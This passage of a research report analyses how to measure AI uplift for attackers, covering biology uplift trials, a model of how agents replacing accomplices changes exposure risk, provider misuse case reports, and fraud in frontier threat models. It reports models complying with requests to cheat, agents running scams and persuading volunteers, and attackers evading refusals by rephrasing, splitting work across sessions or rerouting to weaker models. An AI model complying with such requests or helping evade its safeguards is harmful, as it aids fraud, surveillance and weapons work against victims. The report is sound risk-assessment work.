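| Writing a keyword script | 10 hours of programming, then 50 hours reading the files it picks out | $1,200 | 4 times |
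| Using last year's model | $100 in fees, plus 20 hours of checking | $500 | 1.7 times |

Every row uses the same agent, but its advantage ranges from 1.7 to 33. A test of knowledge would show no uplift, because the extortionist already knew how to read a file.

The most informative baseline is usually the cheapest alternative available to the particular attacker. For an extortionist who can already use last year's model, the agent cuts costs by a factor of only 1.7. Without that model, the factor is 4 for one who can program and 33 for one who can't program and has nobody to hire or buy from. This fits CSIS's advice to test novices, experts, organisations and states separately, with and without a model.

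Some earlier disputes were about which of these baselines to use. Rohlf, in his objections to the Illinois studies, and Easterly, in her objections to Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, both in effect argued for using ordinary automation as the baseline.

### The case for keeping search

Knowledge is still the bottleneck for some steps, and search is still a sensible baseline for those. Someone who can't work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing would probably look for an explanation online. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends the internet as the baseline by calling it the "most easily accessible alternative". The internet is also available to nearly every attacker, unlike a criminal service or a skilled accomplice.

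Comparing an agent with search doesn't guarantee a reassuring result either. Anthropic points out that the internet is full of contradictory information, and that a website can't help in real time when someone gets stuck. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak responded to the view that models only supply what a search would find. He said this might have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today", citing evaluations by OpenAI and its experts.

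Barak's claim is narrow, because a model can be better than search without enabling a novice to build a weapon. Barak acknowledged that OpenAI could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to do this. The reply is also about information, so it doesn't help in choosing a baseline for an agent that does the work itself.

The marginal-risk argument still applies when the baseline changes, since Kapoor and colleagues never tied it to search. But the comparator is often left unstated, and that has to change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping the phrase "human uplift study" and instead naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative. It also objects to "uplift" because the word presupposes that AI helps, which is what a trial is supposed to test.

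### Three trials against the internet

Human trials remained uncommon after early 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers in July 2025, listed a trial for only one of them, Anthropic. Two larger studies by other researchers followed in February 2026. In all three, the control group could use the internet but not AI.

| | Acquisition planning (Anthropic) | Laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | Computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) |
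|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8–10 per group | 153 | 57 |
| Time | Up to two days | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Task | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Complete three laboratory tasks that model part of making a virus | Answer biology questions and solve design problems |
| Result with the internet only | Average score 25% | 6.6% completed all three | About 5% accuracy |
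| Result with AI as well | Average score 63% | 5.2% completed all three | Over 17% accuracy |

Anthropic ran the planning trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The participants with AI used a version of Claude without safeguards, and staff from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Opus 4 multiplied the average score by 2.53, and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, multiplied it by 1.70. Anthropic had decided that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a factor of 5 would add significant risk. It considered Opus 4's result close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out needing ASL-3 safeguards.

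The ratio depends heavily on a control group of 8 to 10 people. If they had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same performance with Opus 4 would have given a ratio of about 2.9, above the limit. Ho and Berg (2025) object in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic did not explain where the limits came from or publish the scoring rubric. They also note that the upper limit, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%, which no model could have reached if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means a difference in scores, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying the stronger safeguards, given the uncertainty.

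*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants were given goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus).

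With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect on completion precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

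In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems that needed only a computer. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds each worked either with AI or without it. Novices were about three and a half times as accurate with AI. The headline result, that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

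In the same study, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert results. On a test of practical virology, for example, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. This comparison with experts is the closest any of the three trials came to using a hired specialist as the baseline. It probably overstates the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and a specialist working for an attacker would have longer.

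### Why the results differ

The obvious difference is that the laboratory participants had to handle the cells themselves, whereas a model can write most of a plan. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching a technique is more useful than reading about it. Both results fit the view that AI helps more with knowledge than with manual skill.

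The scoring also differed. Anthropic gave partial credit, whereas Hong and colleagues counted only people who finished all three core tasks. Every participant's plan in Anthropic's trial contained at least one critical failure, so counting only plans without one would have given 0% in both groups, much closer to the laboratory result. Results on the intermediate steps in the laboratory, which resemble partial credit, favoured the group with AI.

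In the written trials, participants could submit text that the model had produced, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that many did. Those trials therefore partly measured execution uplift, on tasks where the execution was writing. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. An attacker who left such a task entirely to the model might do better than one who used it as an adviser, so a trial of assisted people can underestimate what the model could do as an agent.

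There is a hint of the same thing in the laboratory trial, where participants had trouble assembling DNA partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents, a failure of design rather than manual skill. In the computer-based study, people who could program scored 77.8% on a fragment-design task with AI and 16.7% without it. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent, which could write and run its own code, got a perfect score on a fragment-design task in nearly every run. These tasks were not identical to the laboratory one, but an agent might well have solved a problem that stopped many people using a chatbot. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to models with additional tools.

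The control group's resources can change how much AI appears to help. In the computer-based study, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, and AI did not help as it had elsewhere: novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Much of the benefit on other problems may have come from finding the right source. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally omitted part of the problem's instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

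None of the three trials shows how an agent compares with an accomplice, a criminal service or a script. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging and forbade posting on forums, so that participants couldn't get help from other people. This isolated the effect of AI on a novice working alone, but a real attacker might ask someone for help.

Testing every combination of actor and alternative at this scale would be impractical. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests giving up on statistical power and describing in detail how AI helps or fails to help, using a protocol that matches an explicit risk model. Small descriptive studies could show which steps an agent takes over and what people would otherwise use. But a developer with a numerical threshold still needs an estimate of how large the uplift is, and a handful of participants can't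 provide one. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, which had eight people and basic tasks, found no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to improve the results.

### When last year's model is the alternative

If attackers can already use last year's model, it is often their easiest alternative to a new one. But comparing each release only with the one before moves the baseline every time, so every release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing.

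Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI, and each new model raises that chance by a quarter over the previous model. A developer that requires stronger safeguards only when a new model raises the chance by at least half over the previous one will never require them. Yet the chance will be about 3% after five releases and more than 9% after ten.

In Anthropic's planning trial, the uplift over the internet was 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. With Sonnet 3.7 as the baseline, it would have been only about 1.1 for Sonnet 4 and 1.65 for Opus 4. This comparison is rough because Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round. In the same system card, Anthropic used Sonnet 3.7 as the baseline for a test of creative biology, but warned of a "frog-boiling effect" and treated the result as weak evidence.

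OpenAI used the same reasoning when it rated ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical weapons, even though each recent improvement "may appear minor" in isolation. If it had asked only whether the agent was much more dangerous than o3, the modest differences in its test results would have been a reason not to add safeguards.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem. OpenAI measures biological assistance against the tools of 2021, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps that date. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models as its baseline, estimated from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement. But a world without language models is getting harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, but four of its 76 members still reported occasionally using AI to help them study.

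OpenAI's cyber threshold, where agents matter most, has no such date. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, a phrase the newer framework repeats. If last year's agent already removed a bottleneck, it is unclear whether that bottleneck still "exists" for this year's agent to remove. A literal reader could conclude that this year's agent is less dangerous than last year's, even though it can do everything last year's could.

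### Open models and the case for a current baseline

A fixed baseline measures the total uplift but not the effect of withholding a particular model. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, keeping another one private may change very little. Developers of open-weight models can make this argument more often as open and closed models converge. Zhang reports in the master's project on threat actors that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge in August 2025. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

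In that result, the similar scores from other open models suggest that releasing gpt-oss added little on this test. The similar score from a closed model doesn't support that conclusion. OpenAI can monitor a closed model, ban its users or withdraw it, and an attacker who loses access to it gains a great deal from an open model that is just as good.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful but shouldn't be the only test, especially for open models. Each release would become part of the baseline for the next, and nobody could take any of them back. The paper recommends leaving a margin of safety, for example by setting a threshold halfway to the level of human experts.

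In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise want open models to trigger concern at lower levels of capability than closed ones. Their view carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open models itself. They also note that running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the danger, and they expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But one group that removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version with many others.

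A developer needs the fixed baseline to judge whether attackers have become dangerous enough to justify strong safeguards, and the current one to judge how much a safeguard on this model would reduce the danger. If comparison with the current baseline shows that withholding a model would achieve little, that may be a reason to release it, but it is not evidence that the total risk is low.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tries to combine the two. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions should prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but its requirements could still weaken gradually, because OpenAI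 would measure the added risk against a world that already contains the other company's model, and could relax them again if a competitor's standards fell further.

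## Fewer accomplices and less exposure for the attacker

In the invented extortion case, hiring people to read the stolen files cost $6,400 in wages and supervision. That figure did not include the risk that a reader would recognise a name and call the police. An accomplice is another person whose labour or skill an attack would need without an agent, and any accomplice may refuse, make a mistake or inform. An agent that does an accomplice's work can therefore make an attack safer for the attacker as well as cheaper.

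### Why accomplices are a liability

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008) that terrorist leaders have to trade security against control. To make operatives hit the right targets, a leader has to send instructions, check the results and punish disobedience, which creates contacts that the authorities can discover. A leader who leaves operatives alone is harder to catch but can't be sure what they will do.

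Operatives often have different goals from their leaders. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Members in hiding also know less than their leaders about how the public is reacting, and isolation can lead a cell to value action for its own sake. In 2005 senior leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq had to tell a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, or "people will start fighting us in the streets".

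Recruits are also scarce. Shapiro and Siegel point out in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (2012) that few people will become terrorists even where many believe in the cause, and that recruiting brings its own security risks. A leader therefore can't simply dismiss a bad operative, and needs some record of who has behaved well, which is dangerous to keep. In 1986 French police found documents belonging to the Basque group ETA in a chair factory and, with Spanish police, used them to plan a series of damaging raids. The next year, French police captured one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

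Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist groups. They found significant conflicts between leaders and operatives in 57 of them, and record-keeping or other monitoring that could have helped the authorities in 25. People who survive and write memoirs are not a random sample, but they have reasons to leave out conflicts and record-keeping, so the true rates may be higher.

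Many of the quarrels were about money. In the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander reprimanded an explosives expert who had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the difference. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*, attribute some of this to middlemen, whom leaders cannot monitor closely without endangering the group. Shapiro adds that middlemen tend to be less committed than fighters, because handling money and logistics is less dangerous. An agent could do much of that work, such as keeping accounts and booking travel.

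The tradeoff may be less rigid than Shapiro suggests. Marone (2014), reviewing Shapiro's book *The terrorist's dilemma*, points to the Provisional IRA, which reorganised itself into cells between 1976 and 1979, set up an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. It became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to the group adopting new "organizational technology", which he considers rare in terrorism. AI agents could be another such technology, and much easier to copy.

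### The argument from coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the point about accomplices to seizing a whole country. Coups have needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails, and the prospect of refusal deters some people from trying. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need for their cooperation.

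This argument is mainly about people who are already powerful, such as heads of state and leaders of AI companies. It depends on AI that can replace people across an army or a government, and on a small group controlling that AI. An ordinary criminal has neither, but AI could also replace accomplices in smaller operations. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the "minimum viable coalition" for targeted political disruption will shrink as other developers match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models. Even if that prediction is right, a group that could disrupt a country's infrastructure would still be far from able to govern it.

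### The chance that somebody exposes the plot

A simple model shows how much difference the number of accomplices could make. Suppose n people know about a plot, and each independently has a chance p of exposing it, whether by informing, getting caught or being careless. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of exposure is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each participant independently has a 5% chance of exposing a plot, a plot with eight people has about a 34% chance of exposure, and one with two people has about a 10% chance. An agent that replaces six of the eight therefore cuts the risk of exposure by more than two-thirds, provided that nobody is monitoring the agent.

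If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company may detect the plot and stop it, with probability q. The chance of exposure for two people with an agent is then 1 − (1 − p)^2 × (1 − q). This equals the risk with eight people when 1 − q = (1 − p)^6, which gives a q of about 26.5% when p is 5%.

| Arrangement, with p at 5% | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| Eight people, no agent | 34% |
| Two people, agent with no provider watching | 10% |
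| Two people, provider stops 10% of such plots | 19% |
| Two people, provider stops 26.5% | 34% |
| Two people, provider stops 50% | 55% |

The 5% figure is invented, and the break-even point depends heavily on it. If each person has only a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the provider would have to stop 6% of such plots to make up for the missing accomplices. At 10% per person, it would have to stop 47%.

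The model also assumes that people expose plots independently, but accomplices are often friends or relatives who protect one another, and one police raid can catch them all. In the extreme case where either everyone gives the plot away or nobody does, the risk is 5% whether the plot involves eight people or two, so replacing six of them does not reduce the attacker's risk. However, eight people have to exchange more messages than two, so each extra member may also increase the others' risk.

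Accomplices also differ in how likely they are to expose the plot, so the benefit to the attacker depends on which ones an agent can replace. Suppose two founders each have a 1% chance of exposing it and six hired helpers each have a 6% chance. Replacing the helpers with an agent cuts the total risk from 32% to 2%. But if the agent can replace only six careful people at 1% each, and the two who remain meet suppliers or victims in person and have a 15% chance each, the risk falls only from 32% to 28%.

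Finally, the model treats every kind of exposure as equally final, although a provider may only close an account, while an informer may send the whole group to prison. If a provider detects half of such plots but stops only half of those it detects, q is 25%, just below the break-even point.

### Whether machines refuse less often than people

Replacing a person with a model also changes the chance of refusal. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues compared people with models on small acts of cheating in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent per point reported, so they could make more money by lying.

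The first two experiments tested how people behave when they delegate reporting the rolls to a machine. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. This fell to about 75% among people who had to write explicit rules for the machine, about 50% among those who chose example data to train it, and about 15% among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The machines were simple algorithms, and the results concern the people instructing them, who asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out.

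In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine agent. Another 975 people played the human agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions. The main machine agent was GPT-4. A follow-up used a tax game in which participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The table, based on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, gives the rates at which agents obeyed requests to cheat as much as possible.

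| Task | Human agents complied | GPT-4 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The gap persisted when Köbis and colleagues gave people the instructions written for machines and gave machines the instructions written for people, so the wording did not cause it. In a further test of the die-roll task, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%.

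People did not ask machines to cheat much more than they asked other people. The die-roll task showed no significant difference. In the tax game, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of income on average and human agents to declare 85.0%. So the evidence that machines obey requests to cheat more readily than people do is much stronger than the evidence that people give machines more dishonest instructions.

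Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's request worked best, and general reminders about honesty often failed.

These results come from lies worth a few cents and models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't carry over directly to serious crime. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which nearly always agreed to cheat at dice, refused most AgentHarm tasks unless jailbroken. People would presumably refuse more often too if asked to help with terrorism or fraud, but AgentHarm has no human comparison. The experiments also measured only refusal, and human agents had no option to report the person who gave the order.

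Someone who refuses to join a criminal plot still knows about it, so refusals increase the attacker's exposure. If 42% of the people approached say yes, an attacker who needs six accomplices has to approach about 14. Counting the two original plotters, 16 people then know. If each has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, the total chance of exposure is 56%, compared with 34% if only the eight participants knew. If AI agents replaced the accomplices, the provider would have to stop about 51% of plots to make up for the 14 people who would no longer know. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect of refusals, since criminals choose whom to ask and usually sound people out before revealing much.

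An attacker can easily try again after a model refuses. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, Claude refused to help a user linked to China's security services write a weekly report on suppressing dissent. The user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". A colleague who had refused the first request would have recognised the second. A provider can also link the two requests, but only if it keeps and examines the records.

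### Three cases in which a model replaced staff

In several cases in the September report, Claude did work that would normally take a team. In one, a user whom Anthropic links to Chinese state intelligence compiled dossiers on religious figures, including Catholic cardinals and members of Tibetan Buddhist organisations. The user ran four lines of work at once, while Claude translated and summarised sources and filled in standard templates. The templates covered scandals and other material that could be used as leverage against the target.

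In its summary of trends, Anthropic says that this intelligence unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeated the claim. Anthropic's detailed account of the case does not mention the earlier teams or the monthly output. It supports a more modest claim, that a single operator did what Anthropic considers a team's work.

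In the second case, a consultant probably based in Bamako, Mali, worked with the country's intelligence service and used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform covering all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. The platform could produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement and had the warrant check removed from the component that writes dossiers.

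The Malian case fits the argument about accomplices best, because several members of an engineering team would have known that the check was gone, and any of them could have objected or told a journalist. But Anthropic does not report that the consultant tried to hire engineers or that anyone refused. The case therefore shows that a model can replace a team's labour, but not whether the team would have restrained the project.

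In the third case, a cell in northern Yemen was developing guided rockets and missiles. It used several instances of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but the cell hid its purpose and divided the work between sessions. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

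Governments and armed groups differ from the attacker in the exposure model. An intelligence service doesn't fear arrest by its own police and already has staff willing to do the work. In TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic says AI is making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. For such organisations, the main restraint AI weakens may be staff costs, with refusals and leaks mattering less.

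### The people an agent cannot replace

Even in these cases, the attackers needed other people. The Yemeni cell had to build and fire its rocket, and Anthropic found that the groups in its weapons-development cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Lakana 360 can identify people to watch, but somebody has to detain them. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people had to check Claude's work. The operators of a network of fake dating apps in the September report paid people to appear on live video calls.

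One operation used Claude to recruit accomplices who could provide information about Uyghur fighters in the Syrian army. The user worked in Chinese and apparently spoke no Arabic. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude picked out people who might be open to an approach, wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and, in the role of an expert, checked the deception for mistakes. The user then offered people money to report on the fighters' units.

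Claude replaced a translator and an adviser, but the user still needed informants near those units. Finding them meant contacting strangers, any of whom could have reported the approach. Agents may therefore reduce the number of accomplices in some plots and make them easier to recruit in others. If a group uses the saved labour to contact a hundred potential recruits instead of ten, its exposure could rise.

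### Records and the provider as a witness

An attacker who uses a hosted model also gives the provider a record of the work. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A long history of prompts can reveal a plan, its targets and the people involved, much as ETA's papers did, while a spoken order to an accomplice may leave no trace.

Attackers may tell a model who they are. Staff of Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks to hide where they were, then repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles. Providers also exchange information. Anthropic found a political influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a user who had returned to OpenAI's service following earlier enforcement.

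It is much less clear how often detection stops misuse. Anthropic banned the Malian consultant, but the ban did not affect Lakana 360, which runs on local models. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts behind a platform that let researchers in unsupported countries use Claude covertly. Some were virologists doing work that could make a virus more dangerous. The operator was back within days. The platform used a service that did not retain the content of requests, and if Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a model with weaker safeguards. Another user, who was mass-producing fake news in Bangladesh, rotated through 29 accounts.

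Nobody can calculate q from these cases, because the report includes only operations that Anthropic found. Anthropic says weapons-related purchasing is particularly hard to detect. In its example, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods for defence customers through intermediaries. Price enquiries and supplier searches are normal business, but a human purchasing clerk might have noticed that the paperwork concealed the real customer.

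When a model runs on the attacker's own machines, no provider monitors its use, so q is zero. The attacker has to pay for hardware and may have to accept a weaker model, and police who seize the machines may still find records. Some attackers use a hosted model to build software that later runs without it. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that worked offline. In Mali, Anthropic could have detected the project while the consultant was using Claude to build the platform. The platform now runs locally, so its exposure depends on the people who operate it.

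## Whether fraud, scams and harassment belong in frontier threat models

The frameworks that developers apply to their most capable models mostly leave out fraud, scams and harassment because they cover only catastrophes, even though fraud is one of the most ordinary ways to misuse an AI agent. That exclusion was easier to defend when a chatbot could only draft a letter for a fraudster to send. An agent can now hold whole conversations with thousands of victims at once.

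### The rules that leave fraud out

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The table summarizes them and applies each to fraud carried out by agents.

| Criterion | What it requires | Agentic fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Clear for individual victims, less clear at the required scale |
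| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly met: researchers can count clicks and simulated payments, but not yet real losses |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful |
| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost | Probably met on cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | True for many victims, but banks and governments can respond as total losses grow |

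Severity is the hardest criterion for fraud to meet. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage must come from a single event or can build up over years from many separate crimes.

Official loss figures are large but well below that level. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, cite FBI data showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 per victim. British police put losses from romance fraud at £106 million a year. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, cite a much higher estimate from the attorney general of Washington, DC, that phone scams cost American society as much as $40 billion a year. None of these figures separates fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't.

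Phone scam losses of $40 billion a year would take five years to reach $200 billion, the lowest reasonable reading of "hundreds of billions". But only the losses that agents add count as uplift. If agents increased phone scam losses by a quarter, the extra $10 billion a year would take twenty years to reach $200 billion. Agentic fraud therefore meets the criterion only if one adds up losses over a long period or across many countries and kinds of scam.

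Anthropic sets a higher bar in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since April 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and has no dollar figure, unlike the 2023 version. Fraud would have to undermine something like the banking system to qualify. Google DeepMind excludes harms that happen regularly, which would rule out ordinary fraud however large the losses.

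The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to including fraud. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The final version, from July 2025, names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This might include a scam that reached tens of thousands of people or an agent that impersonated a chief executive to a finance director. However, the Act limits systemic risks to those with a significant impact on the EU market or society, so a developer could still argue that most fraud doesn't qualify.

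### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI never made fraud a tracked category, but it did track persuasion from December 2023 until April 2025. One of its persuasion tests, MakeMePay, came close to measuring fraud. Squire (2026) describes the test in *I Do Intend to Deliver*. One model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of a second model, which has been told that it just received $100.

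When OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which of the five criteria they failed. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its published rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This explanation is mostly about politics and doesn't mention fraud.

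*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported reactions to the update. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children or people who know little about AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them. But a safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, because it is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon.

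Radsch is really objecting to the severity criterion, which gives almost no weight even to harm that ruins a person's life. Bogen's worry has some circumstantial support, since OpenAI's models had already reached Medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that could have blocked a release under the 2023 rules. But there is no evidence that this motivated the change, and a High rating no longer blocks a release if the safeguards are adequate.

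Some members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint about a draft of the EU code, which made it voluntary to consider whether a model could spread disinformation. The final code's category of harmful manipulation partly addressed their complaint.

### Phishing and phone scams

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of phishing email.

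| Email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI and the experts tied, but each group had only about 25 people, so by a rough calculation the true difference could be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system researched each recipient online and wrote to them individually. Experts might have done better if they had tailored every email, but the time this takes is what makes tailored phishing expensive. The AI system's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the participants. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable with a large audience, if the attacker recovers the cost of building the system.

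*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a much larger study of 9,000 people at a university. It similarly found that AI-written messages that seemed to come from inside the university worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

Phishing success depends heavily on the email and the audience. Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked at least one link. The study had no human-written emails for comparison. It also measured clicks rather than losses, and other defences may stop a fraud after the click. One volunteer who clicked had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

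Fang, Bowman and Kang tested whether AI agents could complete phone scams once the victim had been deceived. They gave GPT-4o a voice and a browser and had it attempt five common scams, five times each, on real websites. The agents succeeded in 36% of the calls, with rates from 20% for bank transfers to 60% for stealing an email login. For many of the scams, most failures came from mishearing the victim.

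The researchers played the victim themselves and were deliberately credulous, so the study shows that an agent could carry out the steps of a scam but does not test whether it could persuade anyone. A successful bank transfer took 26 actions and about three minutes, and cost $2.51, excluding failed calls. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost about $12.55, which is still very little compared with what a thief could take from a bank account. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which another voice system, ViKing, got sensitive information from people at substantial rates.

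### A week of friendly messages

Some frauds, such as romance-baiting, take weeks of conversation. The scammer builds a friendship or romance by text message and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

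In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, mostly by following scripts. An agent could replace these workers most easily. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies. But none reported an operation that had automated the whole scam. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for models, and that gangs reserved the final stage, taking the money, for senior staff.

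Gressel and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in which 22 volunteers texted with two partners. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of volunteers and the human partners 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more (p = 0.007).

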